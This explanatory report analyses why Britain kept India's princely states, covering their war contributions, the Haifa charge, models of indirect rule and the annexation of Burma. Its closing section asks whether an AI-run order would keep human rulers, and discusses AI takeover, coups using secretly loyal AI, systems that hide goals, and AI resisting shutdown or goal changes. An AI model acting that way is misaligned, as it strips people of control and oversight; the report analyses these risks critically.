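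The princes' troops went mainly to Egypt and East Africa. According to the Commander-in-Chief's final despatch, printed in The London Gazette (1919), India sent six infantry brigades and one cavalry brigade to Egypt in late 1914. The states provided one of the infantry brigades and the cavalry brigade. Three state battalions served in East Africa for three years without a break. Jodhpur's lancers fought in France until early 1918, when they moved to Egypt.

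The princely states contributed nearly 22,000 troops to the First World War, of whom 18,500 served overseas, and about 27,000 labourers and other non-combatants, according to a lecture by the historian A. N. McClenaghan that Mohan reports in *Maharajas ‘helped British in WW-I’*. Salute's *The Contribution of the Indian Armed Forces in the First World War* gives more than 26,000 troops, possibly because it includes men who joined during the war.

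The despatch gives total Indian casualties as 106,594, including 36,696 deaths, but does not list the states' casualties separately. A War Office table running to the end of 1919, cited in 1914-1918-online's *War Losses (India)*, gives 53,486 deaths. Because even the overall total is so uncertain, any estimate of the states' share would be a guess.

The princes also helped the regular Indian Army find recruits. According to *The War Services of Indian States*, Hyderabad appointed recruiting officers at its own expense, and enlistment then rose from 217 men a month to 700. About 5,000 men had joined there by June 1918. That year Patiala, Bikaner and four other states helped form temporary battalions of the Indian Army.

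The largest gifts of money included 6 million rupees (£400,000) from the Nizam and 5 million (£333,000) from the Maharaja of Mysore, according to the Western Front Association's *The Indian Army on the Western Front* (2008).

### Haifa, 23 September 1918

The states' troops won their best-known victory in Palestine. On 19 September 1918 General Allenby's army broke through the Ottoman front north of Jaffa, and his cavalry rode far behind it. He wanted the port of Haifa to land supplies for an advance on Damascus. On 22 September armoured cars tried to enter the town, but artillery and machine-gun fire drove them back.

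The next day Brigadier-General Cyril Harbord approached from the east with the 15th (Imperial Service) Cavalry Brigade, made up of regiments from Jodhpur, Mysore and Hyderabad. The road ran through a narrow gap between Mount Carmel and the marshy Kishon river. Ottoman artillery fired from the mountain, and machine guns on its lower slopes covered the road. Harbord sent part of the Mysore regiment up Carmel to attack the artillery, while a British battery shelled the defenders below.

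At about two in the afternoon, the Jodhpur Lancers charged. They meant to cross the river and outflank the defenders, but the leading horses sank in quicksand. Under fire, the regiment wheeled left towards the mountain, overran the machine guns with lances and swords, and opened the road. It then galloped into Haifa, followed by more of the Mysore men. The other Mysore horsemen charged and captured the guns on Carmel.

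The attackers took about 1,350 prisoners and 17 guns. They lost eight men killed and 34 wounded, very few for cavalry charging machine guns. Major Dalpat Singh, who had led the Jodhpur charge, was among the dead.

The victory at Haifa gave Allenby a working port and showed that soldiers whom the British had once been afraid to arm could carry out a difficult attack. Hyderabad's regiment did not take part in the charge, although Live History India's *The Indian Army* credits all three states. It also calls Haifa the last cavalry battle ever fought, but the brigade charged Ottoman troops again a month later at Haritan, near Aleppo.

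### Compared with the Indian Army

The Indian Army had 150,000 Indian combatants in July 1914, according to 1914-1918-online's *Warfare 1914-1918 (India)*, so the states' 20,000 men were a useful addition of about 13 per cent. They were most valuable in the first months of the war. Just before it began, officials in India had told London to count on only two divisions and a cavalry brigade from India in normal conditions. But by the end of 1914 India had more than 100,000 men overseas, and trained units that the states paid for were hard to replace.

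The states supplied a smaller share of the soldiers as the Indian Army grew. During the First World War, the army sent 552,000 combatants overseas, about thirty for every soldier the states sent. The Punjab, which Dalhousie had annexed, was the most productive recruiting ground in India.

The princes' gifts were small compared with the cost of the war. India's military budget had been about £20 million a year before 1914, and in 1917 the Government of India agreed to contribute £100 million to Britain's war costs. The Nizam and the Maharaja of Mysore together gave less than 1 per cent of that amount.

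Regular payments could be worth more than gifts. Mysore owed the British an annual subsidy of 3.5 million rupees, so its war gift equalled less than eighteen months of these payments.

### How voluntary were the offers?

In 1909 an MP asked whether the princes had any obligation to provide Imperial Service Troops. The government replied that the scheme rested on the princes' own offers and that it had always recognised their "voluntary nature" (Hansard (1909)). The scheme was voluntary, but many of the same princes already owed troops by treaty. If the ruler of Bikaner had refused to volunteer, the British could have invoked the treaty of 1818. Beatson found no such obligation for Junagadh, Maler Kotla or Navanagar, but all three joined the scheme.

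A prince also had reason to worry about how a refusal would look once the Nizam and neighbouring princes had made offers. At Patiala, where Dufferin launched the scheme, the Maharaja was still a boy. A council of regency made the offer of 1887 in his name, so he could hardly have given meaningful consent.

But many princes offered more than the British wanted. The Raja of Sirmur proposed 500 infantry and two machine guns, and the government asked for 150 infantry and 30 sappers instead. After the Maharaja of Patiala began governing for himself, he enlarged his infantry and repeatedly volunteered it for active service. The British declined his help against the rebels in Manipur and again for Chitral. His repeated offers suggest that he was not acting only under pressure.

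McClenaghan thinks many rulers saw themselves as fighting men with a duty to serve, while some felt they owed something for the honours they had received. Others, who had been reforming their states, expected less interference in return for their help. A prince could have had all three motives, and the third suggests that princes saw their help partly as a way to bargain with the British, whom they could not openly resist.

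### A reason for keeping the princes?

Military usefulness was probably not the main reason the British first preserved the states. Canning proposed guaranteeing the princes' successions in 1860, 28 years before Dufferin's speech. He expected the princes to support Britain against a foreign enemy, and the Sikh princes had to provide military service to keep their rewards. But the British limited the princes' armies. If they had kept the states mainly for the soldiers, they would probably have started training them long before 1888.

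Only 27 of the several hundred states had Imperial Service Troops in 1914, yet the British preserved the others too. Annexing a state would not have meant losing its soldiers, because the Indian Army could have recruited the same men directly, as it did in the Punjab. The states' troops saved the British money, but annexation would have given the British the revenue that paid for those troops.

The political value of the help better explains British interest in it. Dufferin said that the princes' offers in 1885 had made a "very striking effect in other countries", and he hoped the new scheme would show the world how highly the Queen valued them. In 1914 ministers circulated Hardinge's telegram for much the same reason. Annexed provinces could supply more men, but they could not provide a public display of hundreds of rulers choosing Britain's side.

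But this help gave the princes little bargaining power. The Nizam made one of the largest gifts of the war and still could not recover Berar.

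## Restraint or cheaper control

The princes gave Britain soldiers and money, but Britain could have raised both by annexing their states. The two main explanations for why it did not are restraint and cheaper control. Restraint means that Britain gave up a gain to keep a promise or uphold a principle, while cheaper control means that it kept the princes because annexing their states would have cost more than it brought in.

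Both explanations predict that the British would leave a prince alone where annexation would have lost money, so most of the surviving states cannot be used to tell which is right. The predictions differ only where annexation was lawful under the government's own rules and would have been profitable. In those cases, the prince should have kept his state if the British were exercising restraint and lost it if they wanted cheaper control.

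Restraint is hard to tell apart from cheaper control because avoiding political trouble also counts as a saving. A Viceroy who spared one prince to avoid frightening the others was choosing cheaper control, though to the prince he would have seemed to be keeping his word.

### An invented state

Suppose a state has a revenue of £100,000 a year (all figures here are invented). The prince pays the British a tribute of £15,000, and they spend £3,000 on a Resident. If they annexed the state, they would collect the whole revenue but spend £70,000 on officials, police and a garrison. Putting down a local revolt would cost them £1 million. The chance of a revolt is 1 per cent a year under the prince and 2 per cent under British rule, because annexation would give his family, courtiers and soldiers a grievance.

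| Invented figures, per year | Prince stays | British annex |
|---|---|---|
| British income | £15,000 | £100,000 |
| Cost of administration | £3,000 | £70,000 |
| Expected cost of local revolt | £10,000 | £20,000 |
| Net gain to the British | £2,000 | £10,000 |

An official who looked only at this state would annex it to gain £8,000 a year. But suppose that annexation also made people elsewhere slightly readier to join a general rising, which would cost £10 million. If annexation raised the chance of such a rising by only 0.08 percentage points a year, or 1 in 1,250, the expected cost would cancel the gain. If it raised the chance by half a percentage point, annexation would lose £42,000 a year.

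Nobody could have measured a change that small. Dalhousie in effect treated it as close to zero, and after 1857 Canning thought it was much larger. British policy could therefore reverse without any change in the value of the land or in anyone's principles. For the same reason, a state's accounts can never prove restraint, because a sceptic can always say that officials feared the wider effect. It is more useful to look at what officials told each other and how they treated people who could do them no harm.

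### Cases that separate the explanations

Dhar, a small Maratha state in central India, comes close to a fair test. The British confiscated it after its troops joined the rebellion in 1857, and Canning's policy expressly allowed confiscation for rebellion. London had it restored to its young Raja anyway. Bell records in *Retrospects and Prospects of Indian Policy* (1868) that Canning objected. Canning also opposed returning the treasures of Tanjore, but London gave the last Raja's property back to his widows. Fear is a poor explanation for that decision, since the widows had no army and had already lost their case in the Privy Council.

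According to Bell, Secretaries of State in London initiated all these acts of restitution, against the advice of the government in Calcutta. Bell supported the princes, but he had little reason to make Canning look grudging, since Canning had guaranteed their successions. Restraint came more easily to ministers in London, who did not have to balance the Indian budget.

The return of Mysore is also evidence of restraint, because Britain gave up revenue it was already collecting, although it recovered part of the loss through a higher subsidy. The decision not to annex Manipur in 1891 fits both explanations, since Lansdowne considered the Queen's wishes and how the other princes would react.

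A dispute over the Dangs, a tract between Baroda and the British district of Khandesh, is better evidence for cheaper control. Benton (2008), in *From International Law to Imperial Constitutions*, describes how the Government of Bombay tried to declare the Dangs part of British India in 1889. The Government of India objected that the inhabitants, the Bhils, needed the personal rule of a British officer "untrammeled by anything but executive orders". Officials thus wanted to keep the Dangs outside British India because that left their own officer freer to act, and they cited no promise to the Bhils.

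### Why the policy changed

In the simplest account of the change, Metcalf argues that the experience of 1857 reshaped British policy as a whole, and that Canning committed Britain to maintaining the states by granting the right of adoption. On this view, the policy began as prudence and later bound officials who had not chosen it.

Saksena (2020), in *Jousting Over Jurisdiction*, puts more weight on ideas. Drawing on the historian Karuna Mantena, she argues that Sir Henry Maine supplied a reason for ruling through princes. Maine believed that British rule was dissolving India's old communities and concluded that only the empire could prevent their further collapse, by making their institutions part of its government.

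In *Indirect Rule and Varieties of Governance*, Naseemullah and Staniland (2016) object that a philosophy of empire cannot explain why the British governed neighbouring places so differently at the same time. After annexing the Punjab in 1849, the British applied their ordinary law in its farming districts but shared power with tribal leaders on the frontier, though the same administration was responsible for both until 1901. Naseemullah and Staniland think officials were weighing costs. They quote Sir Hamilton Grant, who ran the North-West Frontier Province in 1920 and wrote about a tribal militia's pay that, as "a good Scotchman", he was averse to spending a penny more than necessary.

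They are persuasive about differences between places but less so about the change after 1857, when the British began treating the same kind of state differently within a few years. Governing a state like Satara had not become much more expensive, but officials had changed their estimate of the danger, and a theory like Maine's could affect that estimate. Ideas and costs are therefore hard to separate as explanations for this period.

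Indirect rule was also much older than the policy of preserving princes. Michael Fisher's history of the Residents covers 1764 to 1858, and Benton cites it to show that British thinking about paramountcy was well developed before the mid-nineteenth century. Dalhousie annexed states even though he had this cheap method of control available, so its low cost alone cannot explain why his successors stopped.

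### How much the princes kept

Historians also disagree about how much the British gave up. Preserving a state would have taken little restraint if its prince kept his throne but lost all his power. Nicholas Dirks called the Indian crown under British rule "hollow" because he thought only the appearance of the old political order survived. Other scholars have found rulers who used their partial autonomy to build modern governments of their own. British control also depended on particular people, and Robin Jeffrey's work on Travancore examines the relationships among the ruler, his minister and the Resident.

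Saksena credits Ian Copland and Barbara Ramusack with describing how late nineteenth-century officials used legal arguments to strip the states of much of their sovereignty. Maine had made this easier with the idea of divisible sovereignty, which Lee-Warner and others adapted. That let officials call the princes separate allies while claiming a right to intervene in their states. Officials also built up a system of precedents. Sir Charles Lewis Tupper, who compiled the government's decisions in four volumes, drew from the Baroda case the general principle that "incorrigible misrule is a disqualification for sovereign power".

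Benton calls the princes' position "quasi-sovereignty". As Saksena summarises her argument, officials combined domestic and international law into a new "imperial law", under which a state could hold a degree of sovereignty but only the imperial power held it in full. Benton thinks the result was often that law was suspended altogether. *From Raj to Republic*, a history of the transition to independence, similarly calls paramountcy a political fact that the law did not constrain.

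The princes made legal arguments of their own, which Saksena thinks earlier historians neglected. In 1879 the Government of India passed an Act requiring a licence to capture wild elephants, and a year later it extended the rules to an area including the small state of Keonjhar. The Maharaja protested that he had an absolute right to the elephants in his territory and that British Indian laws did not apply there. Travancore and Baroda also invoked territorial sovereignty in disputes over the trial of Europeans and over telegraph lines. Saksena finds that such arguments had limited success. Even limited success suggests that the states' separate status was not a complete fiction.

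Pillai (2025), in *From international to imperial*, a review of Saksena's later book, suggests another reason why officials did not simply deny that the princes were sovereign. British title to much of India rested on conquest. The courts refused to review acts of state, including conquests, so that title was safest if the defeated rulers had been sovereigns too. In Pillai's account, the British worked to establish the princes' sovereignty and then left them little of it in practice.

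This explains the language of British officials better than it explains their policy. Even if Britain's title to Nagpur depended on the Bhonslas having once been sovereign, Britain did not need to keep other rulers on their thrones to preserve that title.

### A model of control through a local ruler

Economists have asked when a self-interested government would leave a local ruler in place even if it had promised him nothing. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) gives the most detailed answer. It models a government that wants a local ruler to prevent disturbances such as riots, raids or tax evasion. In each period, the government either leaves him in charge or intervenes.

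If the government leaves the ruler in charge, he can work to keep order, which is a burden to him, or do nothing. The government cannot see his choice, only the size of any disturbance, and a large one might be due to neglect or bad luck. If the government intervenes, it keeps order itself and can also use extra force, which hurts both sides and does not directly prevent disturbances.

The model assumes that a ruler who makes an effort keeps order better than the government could, and that he would rather make the effort than suffer an intervention. It also assumes that the government would rather intervene than rely on a ruler who does nothing. If the two sides dealt with each other only once, the ruler would do nothing, so the government would take direct control. When they deal with each other repeatedly, the government can punish him after any disturbance above a certain size. He will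 make an effort if

β × D × (U₁ − U₂) ≥ η

η is how much worse off the effort leaves him, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives to the next period. D is how much more likely he is to be punished if he does nothing. U₁ is the value to him, now and in future, of being left in charge, and U₂ is the same for being punished. For example, if effort leaves him 9 worse off, β is 0.9 and D is 0.2 (invented numbers again), punishment must leave him at least 50 worse off.

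If the government could bind itself in advance, it would threaten to intervene forever, because that threat gives the ruler the strongest reason to work. In practice, the ruler would not believe this threat, because using extra force forever would be worse for the government than taking over with as little force as possible. The government will use extra force only if it expects to return to indirect rule and benefit from the ruler's efforts. Interventions are therefore temporary, and harsher ones have to be shorter. They also recur, because bad luck sometimes causes a large disturbance even when the ruler has done his best.

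Padró i Miquel and Yared find that interventions become harsher if effort becomes more burdensome for the ruler, if force becomes less burdensome for the government, or if disturbances do the government more damage. Only the first of these changes also makes interventions more frequent. Interventions almost never happen when both sides care enough about the future.

In the model, a government can hand power back to a local ruler without any regard for his rights. This weakens one common argument that Britain showed restraint, namely that officials often took over a state for a time and later returned it. But Mysore does not fit the model well. Direct control there lasted fifty years and was profitable for Britain, whereas in the model direct control is always worse for the government than leaving a ruler who makes an effort in charge.

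An extension of the model is closer to British practice. If replacing the ruler is easy enough, the government does that instead of using intervention as a punishment. Replacement was easy for the British, since a deposed prince usually had a relative who could take his throne. Padró i Miquel and Yared see a similar difference in the early Roman Empire, though they do not discuss India. Rome usually punished its client kings in the east by demoting them, while it sent destructive expeditions against the German tribes, whose leaders had looser control over their people. Malhar Rao of Baroda was in much the same position as the eastern kings.

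### When governments choose direct rule

*An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues, 2011) argues that, other things being equal, a stronger power is more likely to rule a weaker state indirectly if that state is already centralised, because it can use the existing government. This helps to explain why the British could work through Hyderabad's ministers, but Nagpur also had a working government when Dalhousie annexed it. The theory is better at explaining where indirect rule occurs than why British policy changed after 1857.

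*On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups in eastern Congo, treats indirect rule as a temporary stage. The groups at first relied on village chiefs, who made the groups seem more legitimate. As the groups gained skill and acceptance, they collected more taxes themselves and took over the chiefs' role in justice. The British likewise took over railway jurisdiction and other powers from the princes as their administration grew. But they left the princes on their thrones for ninety years after the rebellion, long after they had learned to govern without them.

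Removing local rulers is also dangerous. Garfias and Sellars studied Mexico in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, where the Spanish Crown had relied on local elites to control conquered territory. They argue that moving to direct rule can provoke elites who are losing power and give ordinary people a chance to rebel while political control is weak. In Mexico, population collapse reduced both dangers and made it easier to introduce direct rule. Awadh in 1857 fits this argument, since the British had just removed the king and dispossessed many talukdars.

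Fear of revolt does not always protect local rulers. Broman (2023), in *Indirect rule and mass threat*, uses a formal model to reconcile two theories of direct rule, and concludes that either a very high or a very low risk of mass resistance can lead to it. The rebellion of 1857 could therefore have pushed the British towards tighter control, and the Punjab's record gave them a respectable argument for it. Fear became a reason to keep the princes because Canning believed they had helped to contain the revolt.

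### A promise that no court could enforce

A prince who lost his state could not sue to get it back. Economists would ask whether the British guarantee was nonetheless a credible commitment, a promise the weaker side can believe because the stronger side would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

In the 1860s there was good reason for doubt. Argyll, then a cabinet minister, had written that the treaties expressed "nothing but the will of a Superior" imposing on a vassal whatever seemed expedient. Bell quoted this as a warning. He thought annexation might return if officials became too proud of their success, if some scandal outraged them, or if they met the "specious temptation of a lucrative 'lapse'". Few defended Dalhousie as openly as Argyll, but a change of ministers might have put men like him in charge of Indian policy.

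The rulers who held adoption sanads could collectively punish Britain for breaking its word, even though no single prince could. Suppose that annexing one state would gain the British £8,000 a year, but that a hundred frightened princes would respond by delaying railway agreements, withholding troops or hiding information. If each prince's response cost the British more than £80 a year, the annexation would lose money. The princes would not need to rebel or even consult each other.

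This kind of protection worked only if the other princes could see when the British broke their promise. Annexation was easy to see because it ended a state. Interference came in small steps, each with its own excuse, and no Maharaja would have risked a quarrel with Britain over Keonjhar's elephants. The guarantee therefore protected a prince's throne much better than it protected his powers. This may explain the pattern Copland and Ramusack describe, even if officials did not plan it from the start.

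The loyalty condition also weakened the promise, because the British could present breaking it as a lawful punishment. Northbrook reduced that risk in Baroda by pledging before the ruler's trial to keep the state under Indian rule, so a conviction would not lead to annexation.

A Viceroy usually served for about five years, so he could take credit for a new province and leave his successors to deal with the resentment. By 1870 London had a reliable telegraph link to India and could restrain Viceroys more easily. Dalhousie had annexed Nagpur without waiting for an answer from London, which a later Viceroy would have found much harder to excuse. But the telegraph did nothing to prevent annexations that ministers in London wanted themselves.

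Because Canning's guarantee was general and public, it made annexation harder for every later Viceroy, including those who would have liked to annex. It therefore does not fit a simple version of the cheaper control explanation, in which the British would have preserved each state only for as long as it suited them.

### Upper Burma

The British annexed Upper Burma in 1886, despite the Queen's statement in 1858 that she desired no extension of her territory. They had already taken the Burmese coast in two wars, the second under Dalhousie. King Thibaw ruled the remaining, independent kingdom from Mandalay. He had no adoption sanad and had never accepted British supremacy.

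In 1885 Thibaw's government sought closer relations with France, which was expanding in Indochina. It also fined the Bombay Burmah Trading Corporation, a British timber company, about 2.3 million rupees for allegedly failing to declare all the teak it had taken from the royal forests. British merchants in Rangoon were already calling for annexation and hoped for a new trade route to China.

In October Lord Dufferin, the Viceroy, sent Thibaw an ultimatum. The king had to receive a British envoy, suspend the action against the company, help British trade with China and follow the Government of India's advice in foreign affairs. These terms would have put him in much the same position as an Indian prince. The British demanded indirect control before they turned to annexation, though they were already preparing an expedition.

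Thibaw did not accept the demand on foreign affairs. British troops invaded in mid-November and took Mandalay two weeks later, and the British exiled Thibaw to western India. Dufferin proclaimed the annexation on 1 January 1886, on the orders of Lord Randolph Churchill, the Secretary of State. Dufferin still had to decide whether to govern through a Burmese king, and he rejected the idea after visiting Mandalay in February.

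Dufferin's reasons were practical. He thought the country was too weak to serve as a buffer between India and its neighbours, and he doubted that a protected king could keep order without constant, expensive British support. It was also hard to find a suitable king. Many of Thibaw's relatives had died in a massacre after he took the throne, and one leading claimant had fled to French territory. But some princes had survived, and in Manipur five years later the government dealt with a similar problem by enthroning a child.

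It is hard to see restraint in the decision to annex Burma. The Queen's stated wish not to extend her territory was broad enough to cover Burma, and ministers ignored it. They could answer that she had promised only to respect treaties and the rights of others, and that Thibaw had lost his rights when Britain conquered him. By that argument, her renunciation of new territory protected rulers who had already submitted to Britain but not independent neighbours. An Indian prince could regret Thibaw's fall without concluding that his own sanad was worthless, so the annexation did little to damage the credibility of Britain's promise to the princes.

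The desire for cheaper control explains the decision to annex Upper Burma better than restraint does, but the British badly underestimated the cost. Former soldiers, royal claimants, monks and villagers resisted for several years, and by early 1887 the British had more than 30,000 troops in the country. The danger that Garfias and Sellars describe was greatest here, because the British had removed the king and disbanded his army before they had an administration to replace them. Officials considering Manipur in 1891 had a recent example of how expensive annexation could be.

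Dozens of hereditary chiefs in the Shan states, in the hills east of the Burmese kingdom, had paid tribute to Mandalay. The British confirmed most of them in office by sanad, took tribute from them and sent officers to supervise them. The same government chose direct rule in the plains during the same conquest, so a general principle of respecting local rulers cannot explain why it treated the hills and plains differently.

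The difference also contradicts the prediction of Gerring and colleagues, since the Burmese kingdom had a royal council and provincial governors and was more centralised than the Shan hills. Their theory might still hold if capturing Thibaw destroyed the authority on which his officials depended, while each Shan chief still had a small working government. A simpler reason for keeping the chiefs was that the hills were poor and difficult to garrison, and the British were already fully occupied with fighting in the plains.

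## Would an order run by AI need human rulers?

The shortage of men that helped the Shan chiefs to keep their hills helped many Indian princes too, and it suggests an argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose that AI systems came to make the main decisions that governments and armies make now, either because they had seized power or because people had handed it over. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

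1. The British kept the princes because they were short of officials, local knowledge, legitimacy (people's belief that a government has the right to rule them) and security against revolt.
2. An order run by AI would be short of some of these things too.
3. It would therefore have a reason to keep human authorities in place.

The first premise is only roughly true, since Dalhousie had the same shortages and annexed states anyway. A weak ruler is safe only while the stronger side believes it needs him. Other reasons could also outweigh the one given here, and the conclusion leaves open how much power the human authorities would keep.

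Writers on AI have mostly used British India as an example of conquest. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), an essay on the dangers of AI far more capable than people, treats the East India Company's growth from trading firm to government as a template for AI systems that people first adopt to manage trade or finance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by CEO Interviews, worries that AI could play human groups off against each other as the Company did with Indian provinces. Others, including Allison Stanger (summarised by the Berkman Klein Center, 2025) and the historian William Dalrymple (reported by Common Dreams), have compared the Company with technology firms. No writer on AI appears to have used Britain's decision to keep the princes after 1857, so the comparison that follows is this report's own.

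### Institutions that depend on people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in general terms, without mentioning the princes, that governments treat people better when they need them. They think governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and because governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers, officials and everyday obedience. This dependence may matter more than voting, but it is easy to overlook because no state has ever been free of it. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse his orders.

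AI could remove this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which are funded by oil or other outside income and can ignore their citizens because they do not need to tax them. In their account, companies and governments adopt AI because those that hold back lose ground to rivals, so this can happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. The needs that support the argument for keeping human rulers would gradually disappear.

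Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so elections can survive when a state has another source of income. But Norway still relies on Norwegians to staff its courts, ministries and army, and AI could take over that work as well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while machines still needed a lot of human help, people would keep much of their leverage, though there was no sign of it stopping by late 2026.

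### Officials and local knowledge

Only a small corps of British officers supervised the princes, but an order run by AI could have far more staff. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) start from an estimate that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies at once, each working day and night. They think the higher figures are more plausible.

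These copies could not repair a canal or arrest a thief without robots. Until there were enough capable robots, the order would need human workers, but that is different from needing human rulers. Indian clerks, policemen and soldiers did most of the work of government in the British provinces, where no prince ruled.

The British also relied on princes and their ministers to tell them what was happening in the states. A minister such as Salar Jung of Hyderabad understood the court and the countryside better than any Resident, and he could choose what to tell the British. Hiding things from AI systems would be much harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance broader and more accurate, and they note that a growing number of people already describe AI models as close friends. They also expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing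 laws mean. A human ruler might then depend on AI to understand his own country. An AI order would still need to find out what people wanted, but it could ask them directly.

### Revolt

The British feared another mutiny, and Canning valued the princes as breakwaters against it. Many of the sepoys who mutinied had homes in Awadh, but an army of drones and robots would have no such local ties. If AI systems could also predict unrest and stop it early, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, a friendly human government would be of little use in containing a revolt.

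A human government would be more useful to an AI order in the early years, while people still ran the power stations, chip factories and data centres. These workers could do serious damage through strikes or sabotage. A government that could keep them at work would be valuable, much as the Maharaja of Patiala was valuable to the British when his troops kept the road to Delhi open. That value would fall as machines took over the work.

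Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with human rulers who use AI to stop depending on other people. A president or general normally needs soldiers to obey him, officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy going. AI systems loyal to him alone could replace all of them. After a coup he could also replace his own supporters, so they would have no leverage over him either.

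The subsidiary alliance had a similar effect on a smaller scale, but the prince did not command the battalions that protected him. A ruler with an AI army might not command it either. Davidson and colleagues describe how company executives could build AI systems that were secretly loyal to them, and note that researchers have already built demonstration systems that hide their goals until they can act on them. A coup might also rely on systems that only pretended to share its leader's aims, and these could take power from him after the coup succeeded. In that case the human ruler would have been useful only in bringing the AI systems to power.

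### Legitimacy and the dispute of November 2026

Of the four things the British lacked, AI systems today most clearly lack legitimacy. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled are similarly intelligent. If the rulers were far more intelligent, people might be unable to judge their decisions or hold them to account.

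In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever accept rule by AI. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected any "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical" cases, though he had also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if human control made those decisions worse.

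Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said governing should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios stood by its report.

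The companies' leaders mostly agreed in public that people should stay in charge. An AI order that wanted people's co-operation in 2026 would have had good reason to act through human governments. But trust in AI can grow. Mills writes that supporters of delegation compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Voters might come to feel the same about human judges or finance ministers.

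Amodei's distinction is reasonable for any single decision, but it may not hold across thousands of them. The princes gave up many of their powers through one practical agreement after another. A government could likewise hand over tax assessment, then policing, then the drafting of laws, and describe each as a task. However, Castro reports that Amodei thought companies might need to slow or stop where automation threatened severe job losses, or where AI was helping to build its successors without enough human supervision.

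### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, offer the most detailed case that people could remain useful to AI systems much more capable than themselves. They consider AI systems that pursue goals people do not share and are strong enough to threaten them. Under present law such a system is its owner's property, and the owner will want to switch it off or retrain it. The system therefore has a reason to resist. They represent the conflict with illustrative payoffs:

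| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gains by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. A promise not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to punish the winner for breaking it.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. People and AI systems could then trade in small amounts, and courts could enforce each bargain. In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. They support this with evidence that trade reduces violence, including a finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims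 have less conflict between the two groups today.

The calculation ignores that a gain now is usually worth more than the same gain later. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just require more exchanges, but that is true only if later gains are worth almost as much as present ones. If each exchange were worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, less than attacking. They could answer that billions of contracts might run at once, so the gains would come quickly. Peace would then depend on how much the two sides had to trade.

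That depends on whether human work stays valuable. Salib and Goldstein think it could, even if AI systems were better at everything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she is better off paying a slower accountant $300. An AI system short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its equipment so that it could use the chips for work it valued more. By the same reasoning, an AI order with billions of copies might still leave some governing to people, as the British left some to local rulers in the Shan hills.

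The reasoning fails if the AI is short of something that people also need. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a reason to take over the world's power supply and let people starve. They also accept that a nearly omnipotent AI would have no reason to trade.

They add that war is wasteful, which gives both sides a reason to compromise. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gave them more. If the AI side instead had a 95 per cent chance of winning (an invented figure), it could expect 76 per cent and people 4 per cent. Both would still gain from peace, but people might have to accept little more than 4 per cent.

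Even if Salib and Goldstein are right, their argument gives AI systems a reason to protect people as workers and property owners, but no particular reason to keep human rulers. They observe that foreign companies and immigrants can hold secure property without the vote. People could be in the same position in an order run by AI.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The British in India were few and far from home, which made local allies valuable but also gave them a base that no Indian rebel could reach. AI systems run in data centres inside countries that people govern, on chips and electricity that people supply, so an AI order would start out more exposed than the British were. But AI systems can be copied, while the British were short of officials for generations. An AI order might therefore need human allies more than the British did at first, and then stop needing them within a few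 years.

People also build and train AI systems, whereas the princes had no say in how Britain educated its officials. Developers can therefore try to make AI systems accept human authority whether or not the systems need it. Anthropic, for instance, told Mills that it trains its AI system, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. If such training worked, human rulers could keep their power even after all four needs had gone. This is the most important and most hopeful difference from India. But Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models resisted attempts to change their goals, so nobody can yet rely on the training.

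AI systems are also doing more of the work of building AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90 per cent of its code in September and was speeding up work on the next model. If people supervise this work less closely, they can be less sure that they have shaped the result.

Finally, an AI order could keep human offices but leave them no power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people still vote and politicians formally decide, while AI systems advise on the laws, draft them and carry them out. Constitutions alone might not prevent this. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), which launches a blog for OpenAI, raises James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" are enough to stop "the encroaching spirit of power".

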